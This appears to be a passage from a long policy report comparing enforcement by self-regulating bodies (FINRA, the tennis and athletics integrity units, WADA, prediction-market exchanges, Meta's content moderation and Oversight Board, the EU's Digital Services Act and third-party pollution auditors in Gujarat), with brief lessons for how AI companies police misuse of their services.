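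The case then returned to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on April 23, 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims, relying heavily on the SEC's power to review or change almost anything FINRA does. The eighth claim was that firms facing FINRA's penalties have a right to a jury. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) explains that this claim would have to go directly to an appeals court. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Alpine's lawyer promised another appeal. It also quotes Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in similar cases, who calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because the SEC works from a record that FINRA's own procedures produced.

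FINRA's legal position is still not entirely secure. In June 2026 another federal appeals court upheld FINRA's authority over a firm's owner who had never registered with it, but raised doubts about deciding such cases without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* describes a separate constitutional challenge that Boustead Securities has brought in Delaware.

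Alpine's partial victory makes expulsion fairer but slower. A firm that FINRA wrongly expels no longer has to close while it waits for the SEC to review the decision, but a firm that is cheating its customers can also stay in business longer. The court was concerned because federal law makes membership compulsory, so expulsion amounts to a ban from the industry. A voluntary association could expel a member the same day with much less legal risk, but the member could keep operating without belonging to it.

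## What have sports integrity units achieved?

FINRA can end a broker's career because federal law makes brokerage firms join it. Tennis's governing bodies can do much the same to a player without a statute. The men's and women's tours, the international federation and the four Grand Slams control almost every tournament worth entering, and they admit only players who have agreed to their anti-corruption rules. A player who breaks the rules can lose access to all these tournaments at once. The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA) enforces the rules. It is an integrity unit, a body that a sport sets up to investigate match-fixing, doping or corruption among its own participants.

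### Handing over the phone

Players confirm every year that the rules bind them. They must report any approach from a fixer, give evidence at hearings and accept bans. If the ITIA has reasonable grounds to suspect corruption, it can demand a player's phone and copy what is on it. But its investigators cannot arrest anyone, search a house or force people who aren't bound by the rules to talk to them.

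Two investigators ran into those limits at Wimbledon's qualifying event in June 2023. They were looking into suspicious bets on matches of Dragos Madaras, a Swedish player, and asked him for the black phone he was using, which police with a warrant could have taken on the spot. He passed it behind his back to his brother Patrick, who ran off with it and later said he had sold it. Patrick had nothing to do with professional tennis, but he had accepted the anti-corruption rules when he signed the form for a guest pass, so the ITIA could charge him too. The hearing officer found that both brothers had failed to cooperate. He rejected a further charge against Dragos because the investigators' written demand arrived late and did not name any device.

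A demand like this is weak if the penalty for refusing it is light. The ITIA's guidelines therefore tie the penalty to the offense under investigation, so that a suspected match-fixer gains nothing by hiding a phone. Anti-doping rules work the same way. In 2026 a tribunal banned Markéta Vondroušová, a former Wimbledon champion, for four years for refusing a doping test. *An introduction from Karen Moorhouse, CEO of the ITIA* argues that a lighter penalty for refusing would create "an obvious loophole".

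Players have challenged the phone searches with little success. Thomas Setodji, a French player, objected to the seizure and download of his phone and lost in a preliminary ruling in November 2024 (ITIA, 2025). He received a ten-year ban, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears final appeals, upheld it in 2026. The rules also apply to people other than players. Azerbaijan's Davis Cup captain was provisionally suspended for refusing to let investigators examine his phone (ITIA, *Anastasia Sukhotina Provisionally Suspended From Tennis*, 2026).

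### From a betting alert to a 20-year ban

Many investigations start with an alert from a betting firm. A firm may raise one when, for example, customers keep placing large bets on an outsider even after the odds have moved against them. An alert alone does not prove corruption, because the firm may have set the odds badly or somebody may have seen the favorite limping. The International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA), which represents regulated betting firms, passed 300 alerts to sports bodies and other authorities in 2025, up from 232 the year before. Tennis accounted for 74, second only to football, according to IBIA's *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity* (2026). IBIA's *2025 Sports Betting Integrity Report* counts 54 matches that authorities proved corrupt with the help of the association's data.

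Two such alerts brought Quentin Folliot, a French player whose best world ranking was 488, to the ITIA's attention. The table summarizes his case using the hearing officer's decision (ITIA, *Quentin Folliot and International Tennis Integrity Agency*, 2025) and the announcement of the outcome (ITIA, *French tennis player Quentin Folliot suspended for 20 years*).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | An alert reports suspicious bets on Folliot and his doubles partner to lose in straight sets |
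| March 11, 2024 | Investigators demand Folliot's phone; he hands it over, and it then locks remotely |
| May 17, 2024 | The ITIA suspends him provisionally; an independent hearing officer rejects his appeal in July |
| April 25, 2025 | The ITIA charges him with 30 offenses and proposes a 20-year ban, or 15 years if he admits them |
| October 20–21, 2025 | A different hearing officer hears the case remotely; Folliot represents himself |
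| December 1, 2025 | She upholds 27 charges, bans him for 20 years, fines him $70,000 and orders him to repay more than $44,000 |

Analysts recovered screenshots of Folliot's messages despite the lock. In June 2023 a contact had offered him €10,000 to lose a match, then raised the offer to €15,000 about two hours before play. Folliot lost in straight sets. The hearing officer only had to find the charges more likely true than not, a lower standard than a criminal court's. She still dismissed all three charges about the January doubles match, which had set off an alert. Betting data gave investigators a reason to look at Folliot, but much of their proof came from his phone.

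The provisional suspension stopped him from playing about ten weeks after the first demand, while the final decision took almost 21 months. Five other players received bans in the same investigation, ranging from six weeks to more than five years. The ITIA had no effective sanction against the syndicate that paid for the fixes, since a tennis ban means little to someone who doesn't play. The agency reports several arrests linked to its wider work on criminal networks, but those required the police.

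### Tennis's first attempt

In August 2007, suspicious betting on a tennis match in Sopot, Poland, embarrassed the sport's governing bodies into commissioning a review from two experienced investigators, Ben Gunn and Jeff Rees. Gunn wanted an integrity unit of seven people, including a betting analyst, but Rees thought the overall threat was minimal and proposed five people and no betting analyst. The governing bodies adopted Rees's model and hired him to run the unit. They agreed to set up the Tennis Integrity Unit in 2008, and it began work in January 2009.

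On January 17, 2016, the eve of the Australian Open, BuzzFeed News and the BBC alleged, citing leaked files, that tennis authorities had ignored repeated warnings about particular players. The journalists wrote that none of these players had been sanctioned and that more than half were about to compete in the tournament. The authorities denied suppressing evidence. Less than two weeks later, they announced an independent review led by a British barrister.

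For the *Independent Review of Integrity in Tennis*, Lewis, Wilkinson and Henzelin (2018) interviewed about 115 players, gathered evidence from more than 200 officials, bookmakers, investigators and others, and obtained some 2.7 million pages of documents. They also surveyed players anonymously in 2017. Of the 3,218 who responded, 14.5% reported first-hand knowledge of match-fixing and 16.4% of a player betting on tennis. Among those who knew of corrupt activity, about 35% thought players rarely or never reported it, and fewer than 6% thought they usually did.

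Several people can know about the same fix, so the 14.5% does not measure the share of players who fix matches or the share of matches that are fixed. The survey went to more than 20,000 players, and roughly one in six answered. Lewis and colleagues point out that fixers may have avoided it, which would lower the figure, while players who had never encountered corruption may not have bothered, which would raise it. Nobody can tell which effect was larger. Still, several hundred players claimed direct knowledge, which makes it hard to believe that the threat is minimal.

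The panel found no evidence of a cover-up, but it found that the unit had never followed up 45 suspicious matches from the 2008 review, had too few staff and made little use of betting data. The governing bodies had always paid what the unit asked for, so money was not the obstacle. The unit's supervisory board had deferred to its independence and given it too little direction. This protected the investigators from interference, but it also meant nobody pressed them on why they still had no betting analyst.

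### Selling the scores

Meanwhile, the International Tennis Federation (ITF) had made the sport's problem bigger. Bookmakers need live scores to take bets during a match, and in 2012 the ITF began selling scores from its minor tournaments to Sportradar, a data company. Bookmakers could offer bets on about 40,000 of these matches in 2013 and more than 60,000 in 2016. Alerts about these matches rose from 15 to 240.

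Players in low-level tennis tournaments were easy to tempt. A 2014 ITF study found that a man had to rank about 336th in the world to cover his costs, even without paying a coach. Winning one of the smallest tournaments rarely brought in more than $4,000, so the €15,000 Folliot later received for losing one match was worth several titles. Players could also take money to lose a game or a set and still win the match.

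The ITF answered that betting had existed before its deal, and Sportradar said it had covered more than 7,000 ITF matches in 2011. The men's tour defended its own data sales more convincingly. It argued that if bookmakers were going to take bets anyway, a contract let the sport demand their help against corruption. Lewis and colleagues accepted that bookmakers were taking bets anyway on the middle level of the game, but saw little evidence of widespread betting on the lowest level before 2012. They concluded that the data sales had greatly worsened the problem.

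Alerts per available match rose about tenfold between 2013 and 2016, so growth in the number of matches alone cannot explain the increase in alerts. But some of the rise could reflect bookmakers watching more closely or reporting more often.

The panel recommended that the ITF stop supplying official live scores from the lowest tier, where tournaments offered $15,000 in total prize money. The governing bodies had already agreed in principle to the panel's draft recommendations, according to the ITIA's *Independent Review Panel finalises route to combat betting-related corruption in professional tennis* (2018). Yet betting on that tier continues, and it produced 20 of the ITIA's 68 alerts in 2025.

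### The agency that replaced it

The ITIA took over from the old unit in January 2021 as a separate company with an independent chair, and added tennis's anti-doping program a year later. The ITIA's *Annual Review 2025* reports spending of $16.3 million, much of it on anti-doping.

| | Tennis Integrity Unit | ITIA |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption cases | 59 successful prosecutions from 2009 to 2018 | 47 people sanctioned in 2025, four of them for life |
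| Betting alerts | 256 in 2017 | 68 in 2025 |
| Staff | 5 in the original plan | 50 in 2025, including anti-doping staff |

The agency now punishes almost as many people in a year as its predecessor did in ten. Whether fixing has declined is less clear. Betting alerts fell by nearly three-quarters between 2017 and 2025, but fixers may have moved to bookmakers that report nothing or learned to place smaller bets. Most of the cases the ITIA proved in 2025 came from behavior that had triggered no alert. Alerts then rose to 31 in the first half of 2026, from 19 a year earlier; Moorhouse reported 21 of them in the first quarter. Repeating the 2017 player survey would be a better test of whether fixing has declined than counting punishments or alerts.

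### When the corruption is at the top

Corruption in tennis mostly involved poorly paid players, but in athletics it reached the president of the world federation. Lamine Diack, who led the federation from 1999 to 2015, took part in a scheme that collected millions of euros from Russian athletes suspected of doping. In return, the scheme's members delayed or covered up the athletes' cases, so that some could compete at the 2012 Olympics. A Paris court convicted Diack in 2020, along with the federation's former anti-doping chief. Better drug tests would not have helped, because the people who received the results were corrupt.

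In April 2017 the world federation handed the work to a new Athletics Integrity Unit, with its own board and authority over officials as well as athletes. Two years later the unit charged senior figures in Russian athletics, including the national federation's president, over forged documents meant to excuse a high jumper's missed doping tests. An in-house department under Diack would have been very unlikely to bring that case. The Russian federation admitted the offense, and the world federation fined it $10 million, half of it suspended.

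The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) oversees such units. Governments and the Olympic movement fund it equally, and it can appeal other bodies' decisions that it considers too lenient. It appealed after a tribunal cleared Jannik Sinner, then the world's top male tennis player, over a positive test. Sinner accepted a three-month ban in February 2025, as Reuters' *Tennis-Building trust crucial, says tennis's anti-doping agency* (2025) reports.

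WADA made the opposite choice about 23 Chinese swimmers who tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, at a meet around New Year 2021. China's anti-doping agency accepted a finding by the country's security ministry that traces of the drug in a hotel kitchen had contaminated their food. It did not suspend the swimmers or announce the positive tests. WADA reviewed the file and did not appeal, and several of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The public learned of the tests only in April 2024, from *The New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD.

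Travis Tygart, head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, accused WADA of helping to cover up the positive tests. He and other critics argued that the rules required provisional suspensions and a public finding even if the swimmers were blameless. They also asked how a prescription drug had got into the kitchen, and why investigators could still find it there more than two months later. WADA replied that the concentrations were tiny, that some swimmers had tested both positive and negative within days, and that it had no evidence to disprove contamination. Its outside lawyers had advised against an appeal. Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor whom WADA appointed to review the case, found no favoritism toward China and called the decision not to appeal reasonable. Critics objected that WADA had picked its own reviewer, and the US government withheld its 2024 contribution of about $3.6 million.

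WADA may well have been right about the science, but its secrecy is harder to defend. If China had announced the positive tests in 2021, rival swimmers and independent chemists could have tested the claim of kitchen contamination while the evidence was fresh, instead of having only files to argue about in 2024.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a particular result in a tennis match or an election. Sometimes a trader already knows the outcome. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains that registered US exchanges have their own duty to monitor trading. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets, can also bring cases. Its chairman, Michael Selig, has called exchanges the "first line of defense" against insider trading, according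 to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Plants the Flag on Regulating Prediction Markets*.

One of those exchanges, Kalshi, noticed that a trader was winning improbably often on long-odds contracts about the contents of YouTube videos. He was an editor who had worked on the videos. Katten's *Know the Outcome?* reports that he didn't cooperate with the investigation, and that Kalshi suspended him for two years, took his $5,397.58 in profits, and fined him $15,000. In February 2026 the CFTC publicized this case and another from Kalshi in an advisory, according to Willkie's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026). In April Kalshi disciplined three political candidates who had bet on their own campaigns. The CFTC meanwhile filed its first insider-trading complaint over prediction-market contracts, against a soldier who allegedly used classified intelligence to trade on Polymarket, another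 exchange, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets*.

On July 31 the CFTC settled with George Santos, a former congressman who had traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while misleading the public about his plans. Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* reports that he gave up about $17,500 in profits, paid a $17,500 penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban. Leaving the ban aside, these terms make cheating unprofitable only if the chance of detection is above 50%. The threshold was about 26% for the video editor Kalshi penalized, so the private exchange's penalty was larger relative to the profit than the CFTC's.

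Kalshi has reason to be strict about insider trading, since customers may leave a market where they keep losing to insiders. But exchanges also earn money from trading, and an insider's bets make prices more accurate. Jacobs, McKay and Salley report that the companies say prediction markets get accurate information to the public faster, while critics see them as unregulated casinos that encourage leaks.

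The CFTC has few staff to back up the exchanges' own policing. It had about 700 employees in 2024, before job cuts the following year, and it oversees the country's futures and swaps markets as well as prediction markets. FINRA, which oversees only brokers, has budgeted for more than 3,800. Ifrah Law describes a Polymarket user who made over $500,000 by betting that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power, shortly before an air strike killed him in February 2026. The trader may have been lucky or well informed, and it is hard for Polymarket to find out which, because its international exchange has let people trade from cryptocurrency wallets without giving a name.

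### What AI companies could borrow

AI companies' terms of use already let them investigate users and close accounts. The companies could also require users to answer questions or hand over records. But a scammer who refused would lose only an account he could replace the same afternoon, whereas Folliot stood to lose the career he had trained for. Most users also have nothing like a world ranking to tie their record to their name.

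The tennis model fits business customers better. A reseller that passes thousands of people's requests to Claude or ChatGPT has a contract and a business to protect. An AI company could require it to keep records of who sent what, produce them on request, and lose access if it refused. The model also suits an AI company's own staff, who can be identified and have salaries and reputations to lose. Applying it to either group would do little about a fraudster with a stolen credit card.

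Shared alerts look more promising. Bookmakers report fixers partly because fixing costs them money, and banks have a similar interest in reporting scams. A bank sees the payments and the complaints but not the chatbot conversations behind them, just as a bookmaker sees the bets but not the player's messages. If a bank sent an AI company the details of a suspected scam, the company's investigators would know which accounts to examine. In the dating-app case, Anthropic sent information to Apple and Google. Regular reports from them to Anthropic might have exposed the studio sooner.

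AI companies would find this approach hard to copy because they handle far more cases. The ITIA can assess every one of its 68 alerts a year and spend 21 months on a player like Folliot. Anthropic closed about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, so it could give only a tiny fraction of them a similarly thorough investigation and an independent hearing. The best candidates are the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as cutting off a business that depends on the model or reporting a customer to the police.

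## What has content moderation shown about platforms that judge themselves?

Social media companies were banning users long before AI companies were. They police themselves through content moderation, which means reviewing users' posts and removing or demoting some of them. As at AI companies, software makes most of the decisions and people review a small share.

The big difference between social media and AI chat is that most posts are public. Anyone who finds a threat on Instagram can report it and check the next day whether it is still there, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that with a stranger's ChatGPT conversation.

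Some platforms also estimate how much abuse they miss, which makes their ban counts easier to interpret. Meta acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, but it estimated that fake accounts still rose from about 4% of daily users to 5% over the same period.

### Six weeks of hate-speech tests

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a voluntary EU code on illegal hate speech. They promised to review most reports within 24 hours and remove posts that broke the rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then tested them roughly once a year. In each test, civil-society groups and a few public bodies spent about six weeks reporting posts they considered illegal. They first posed as ordinary users and, if a platform ignored a report, submitted it again through channels reserved for trusted organizations.

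The figures below come from the European Commission (2016), PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, eucrim's *6th Evaluation of Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*, the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026).

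| Test period | Organizations reporting | Posts reported | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 12 | 600 | 40% | 28% |
| November–December 2019 | 39 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71% |
| March–April 2021 | 35 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% |
| March–May 2022 | 36 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| November–December 2025 | 41 | 3,356 | 57.7% | 60.6% |

The average removal rate peaked at 72% in results published in early 2019. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) called that level satisfactory because the line between illegal hate and protected speech is often hard to draw. The average then fell, although YouTube's rate rose from 58.8% in 2021 to 90.4% in 2022. The last row shows results under a revised code, and the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns that they cannot be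 compared with earlier rounds because the method differs too much.

Campaigners, not courts, decided which posts were illegal, so a perfect score would not be 100%. In 2022 Facebook removed 69.1% of the posts reported to it and disputed 15.5%. If it left up every post it disputed, about another 15% stayed online even though Facebook had not disputed them.

The tests probably made the platforms' moderation look better than it usually was. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, surveyed and interviewed the groups that did the reporting. The Commission told companies roughly when a test would happen, and a sudden burst of reports is easy to spot. One participant said that nobody in the relevant departments took sick leave or holidays during the tests. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew when they were being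 tested, but doubted that it affected their behavior.

Some of the groups then ran their own tests without telling the platforms. With few exceptions, the platforms removed a smaller share of posts within 24 hours than in the official rounds. Many of the same organizations collected both sets of data, so stricter reporters probably don't explain the difference. In one series, platforms assessed 98% of reports from Estonia and Slovakia but 2% of those from Romania. Language can matter too. INACH, a network of anti-hate groups, says in its *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) that platforms took down nothing in Maltese in the 2025 round, even though volunteers in Malta translated the posts they reported.

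Speed has been a poor measure of moderation quality. A Slovak group found that in 2025 TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess ordinary users' reports of illegal content, but left nearly 80% of the content up. Facebook took a median of 41 days. According to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, platforms removed more than 85% of the content that expert organizations reported through their special channels. A company could therefore meet a 24-hour target by rejecting reports quickly, and could do well in tests by expert organizations while handling ordinary users' reports badly.

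### Promises that companies withdrew

The EU also has a code on disinformation, which began in 2018. Its signatories promised, for example, to cut off advertising money to sites that spread falsehoods and to work with fact-checkers. Twitter left in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought it, and faced no penalty for leaving because the code was voluntary. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos. The code became part of the EU's platform law that July, but companies can still choose whether to sign. Meta remained a signatory, though in its report for the second half of 2025 it said it was still evaluating which practices apply to its products.

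That January, Meta had ended its American fact-checking program in favor of Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. It also limited its automatic scans to severe violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Meta now allowed users to call gay people mentally ill, which its rules had forbidden.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company's old approach had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship". The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) notes that Meta gave no examples and no data on error rates. In its announcement, Meta did roughly estimate that one or two in every ten removals may have been wrong. With millions of removals a day, that would mean hundreds of thousands of daily mistakes, which is a serious reason to change. But Zuckerberg also called the recent American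 elections a "cultural tipping point" and promised to work with President Trump against foreign censorship. Without the error data, nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the decision to change was due to mistakes rather than politics.

The timing fits Maxwell and colleagues' prediction that companies drop voluntary measures once a law looks less likely. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta was testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for fact-checkers there.

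### Special treatment for prominent users

Meta usually takes down an ordinary user's post when it decides that the post breaks its rules. Under a program called cross-check, the same post by someone on a special list stays up until other staff have reviewed it. *The Wall Street Journal* exposed the program in September 2021, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Cross-check covered millions of accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a confidential 2019 review in which the company called its favoritism "not publicly defensible".

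Meta then asked for advice from its Oversight Board, a panel of academics, journalists and other prominent figures that the company had set up and funded to review its moderation. The board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, explains how the lists worked. A listed user's post could go through as many as five reviews, and it stayed up for good if any one reviewer found no violation. If each of the four extra reviewers had an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing a bad post, about 34% of bad posts would survive.

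The reviews took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for American users. The longest took 222 days. Posts get most of their views soon after they go up, so removing them late may achieve little. When the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, they stayed up for over a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog, and received 56 million views.

Meta had a reasonable case for reviewing some posts a second time. Clegg (2021), in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, gives the example of journalists in war zones, whose reports moderators can mistake for support for violence. On review, Meta cleared between 30% and 90% of listed users' flagged posts, depending on the period, so the first decision was often wrong. But Meta could not show that cross-check was more accurate than its ordinary process. It also chose whom to protect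 partly by how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake. That criterion favors people who can embarrass the company over most war reporters, who cannot reach its chief executive.

The Board asked to see the list. Meta refused on privacy grounds, then handed over limited data without names almost five months after the first request. In March 2023 it agreed to adopt 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations fully and 15 partly, rejected five and was still considering one. It would not disclose who had protection or let users apply for it, because it feared that bad actors would exploit the system. Meta also accepted that, since it is a business, "economic considerations will inevitably be a factor" in its work.

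An AI company could be as lenient toward a customer that spends millions on its models as Facebook was toward Neymar. Outsiders would be less likely to notice, because Neymar's followers could see what he had posted, while a customer's exchanges with a model are usually private.

### Earning money from scam ads

Meta's conflict of interest is more direct with advertisers, because it loses revenue when it bans one. In November 2025 Reuters published details from Meta's internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the prize-winning stories, including Meta's replies.

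| What Reuters found in the documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Meta projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive"; the real figure was lower, but Meta did not disclose it |
| It banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged other likely scammers higher prices | Higher prices made suspects less competitive; in tests, scam reports fell and ad revenue dipped slightly |
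| In the first half of 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| Executives decided to act only when regulators were about to | That is not company policy |

A high threshold protects honest advertisers from wrongful bans, but 95% is very high for fraud. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being a scammer, banning them all would stop about 90 scammers and hurt about ten honest businesses. Meta's rule would ban none of them and charge all of them more. Big spenders got further leeway, and some collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

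Meta's case shows how the incentive inequality works in practice. The company expected fines of up to $1 billion, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. Staff wrote that these earnings almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. The vetting team could sacrifice $135 million, less than 4% of the six-month earnings.

Meta's record with Chinese advertisers suggests that it lacked the will to enforce its rules more than the ability. Scams and other banned ads brought in about 19% of its revenue from these advertisers in 2024. A dedicated team cut that to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Meta said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. In May 2025, though, when a sample of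 accounts turned out to have run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month, one employee explained that Meta would not punish the agencies responsible because "the revenue impact is too high".

Meta also points to a 58% fall in users' reports of scam ads over 18 months. This could reflect real progress, but users may have given up on reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who messaged people.

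The ads were always public, so anyone could see that moderation was failing. Outsiders learned about the thresholds and revenue limits that helped explain the failure only because someone leaked them.

### What the Oversight Board can change

The Board began work in 2020. It can overrule Meta on whether a particular post stays up, but its wider recommendations are not binding, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains. In 2023, the Board ordered Meta to remove a Facebook video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending him for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him.

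The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* reports that the Board had made 317 recommendations to Meta. Meta had implemented, was working on or said it already followed 74% of them. Counting all three as success is generous. In a later progress report covering 89 recommendations, Meta listed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term work, and planned no further updates on the other two. Still, the Board forced Meta to explain cross-check, its system for favored users, in a detail that no AI company has matched for its own treatment of favored customers.

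Account bans are the penalty that matters most for AI misuse, but the Oversight Board was late to review them. Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) describes a case accepted in late 2025 as the Board's first review of Meta's approach to disabling accounts. In June 2026 the Board raised "serious questions" about due process in such bans, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). An AI company that set up a similar board would need to have it start with bans and let its members read private conversations.

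### Sharing digital fingerprints

Platforms cooperate best on material that they all agree to remove. A company turns a known image of child abuse or terrorism into a short code, called a hash, and adds it to a shared database. Other companies compare new uploads with the hashes, so they can find copies without exchanging the images. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) supplies hashes of child-abuse images. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a database for terrorist material. Each member decides what to do about a match.

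The method works well on exact copies but less well on altered ones. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, so about 300,000 were posted before they were removed. People had edited the footage, and Facebook added fingerprints for more than 800 versions to the shared database.

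Agreement about what is illegal also matters. INHOPE's *Point de Contact publishes 2025 transparency report* reports that a French hotline classified 45,086 items as illegal in 2025. The overall removal rate was 97%, but it was only 64% for intimate images shared without consent, where the picture itself rarely shows whether the person consented.

Shared lists can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly adds a news photograph, the others may remove it too, and outsiders can't check an entry by reading its fingerprint. The bigger limitation for AI companies is that a fingerprint can't match a fake nude that a model has just made, or a scam script that it rewords for every victim.

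### Adding a law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) made many of these voluntary practices mandatory. Since August 2023 the largest platforms have had to assess the risks their services create, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. Platforms must also explain their removals and hear appeals. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. The revised hate-speech code has been part of this system since January 2025, and auditors check seven of its 12 signatories for compliance with their commitments.

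In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million, on X for selling blue check marks that misled users about who was verified, keeping an inadequate archive of its ads and obstructing researchers. None of the charges was about leaving illegal posts online. The case took almost two years, and X challenged the fine in court. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data, and that Meta made it too hard for users to report illegal content. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over Grok's sexualized images.

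A fine the size of X's would equal about a week of Meta's revenue from the scam ads with the highest legal risk. The maximum fine would be a much stronger deterrent, because six percent of Meta's 2024 revenue is nearly $10 billion, more than the $7 billion a year it earned from ads with clear signs of fraud. It is doubtful that the Commission would ever impose such a fine on an American company, partly for political reasons. Weeks after the X decision, the US government barred five people from entering the country over what it called censorship of Americans. They included a former EU commissioner and the head of CCDH, the group that counted Grok's images.

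### When platforms remove too much

Fines and removal targets can also push platforms to delete lawful speech, since they rarely face serious consequences for wrongly deleting a post. The Oversight Board has reversed Meta's removal of an Indigenous artist's work against hate, a breast-cancer awareness post and a newspaper's report about the Taliban. Governments can add to the pressure. In an August 2024 letter to Congress, Zuckerberg wrote that Biden administration officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta in 2021 to remove some COVID-19 posts, including humor and satire. He regretted not objecting more openly, but accepted that Meta had made the decisions itself.

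It can be hard to tell whether a platform removed content under pressure or by mistake. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, describes how the Oversight Board criticized Meta in October for removing content linked to an American protest movement and to Brazil's election. Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics suspected suppression. People noticed the removals because the content had been public.

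Mistakes about private material are harder to expose. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account, *The New York Times* reported in 2022.

Appeals reveal some of these errors. In the first quarter of 2019, Facebook acted on 4 million items for hate speech, received 1.1 million appeals and restored 130,000 items. About 12% of appeals succeeded, close to the 10.6% that succeeded at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The restored items were about 3% of those Facebook had acted on. This is a rough minimum for the share it got wrong, because users did not appeal nearly three-quarters of its decisions.

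Meta found more of its moderation mistakes when it looked for them. After the cross-check scandal, it introduced software that picks out decisions to remove posts that are likely to be wrong, whoever wrote the posts, and sends them to a reviewer. In early 2022, reviewers overturned 70% to 80% of the decisions they checked. Meta's ordinary error rate was surely lower, because the software chose doubtful cases. But Meta had too few reviewers to check every case, and it removed unchecked posts after two to four days even though most were probably harmless. An AI company with enough reviewers could check its bans the same way, without waiting for appeals or showing anyone's conversations to outsiders.

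## Does it matter who pays and appoints the inspector?

Meta can have a second reviewer check its moderators, but the public has to take the company's word for the result. An outside inspector would be more convincing, unless the company chose and paid that inspector. The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

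### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 many of Gujarat's dirtier plants have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar a firm that filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Doing one properly at a typical textile factory would cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. Auditors, plants and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable.

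The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Back-checks | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced repeat measurements of 20% of readings |
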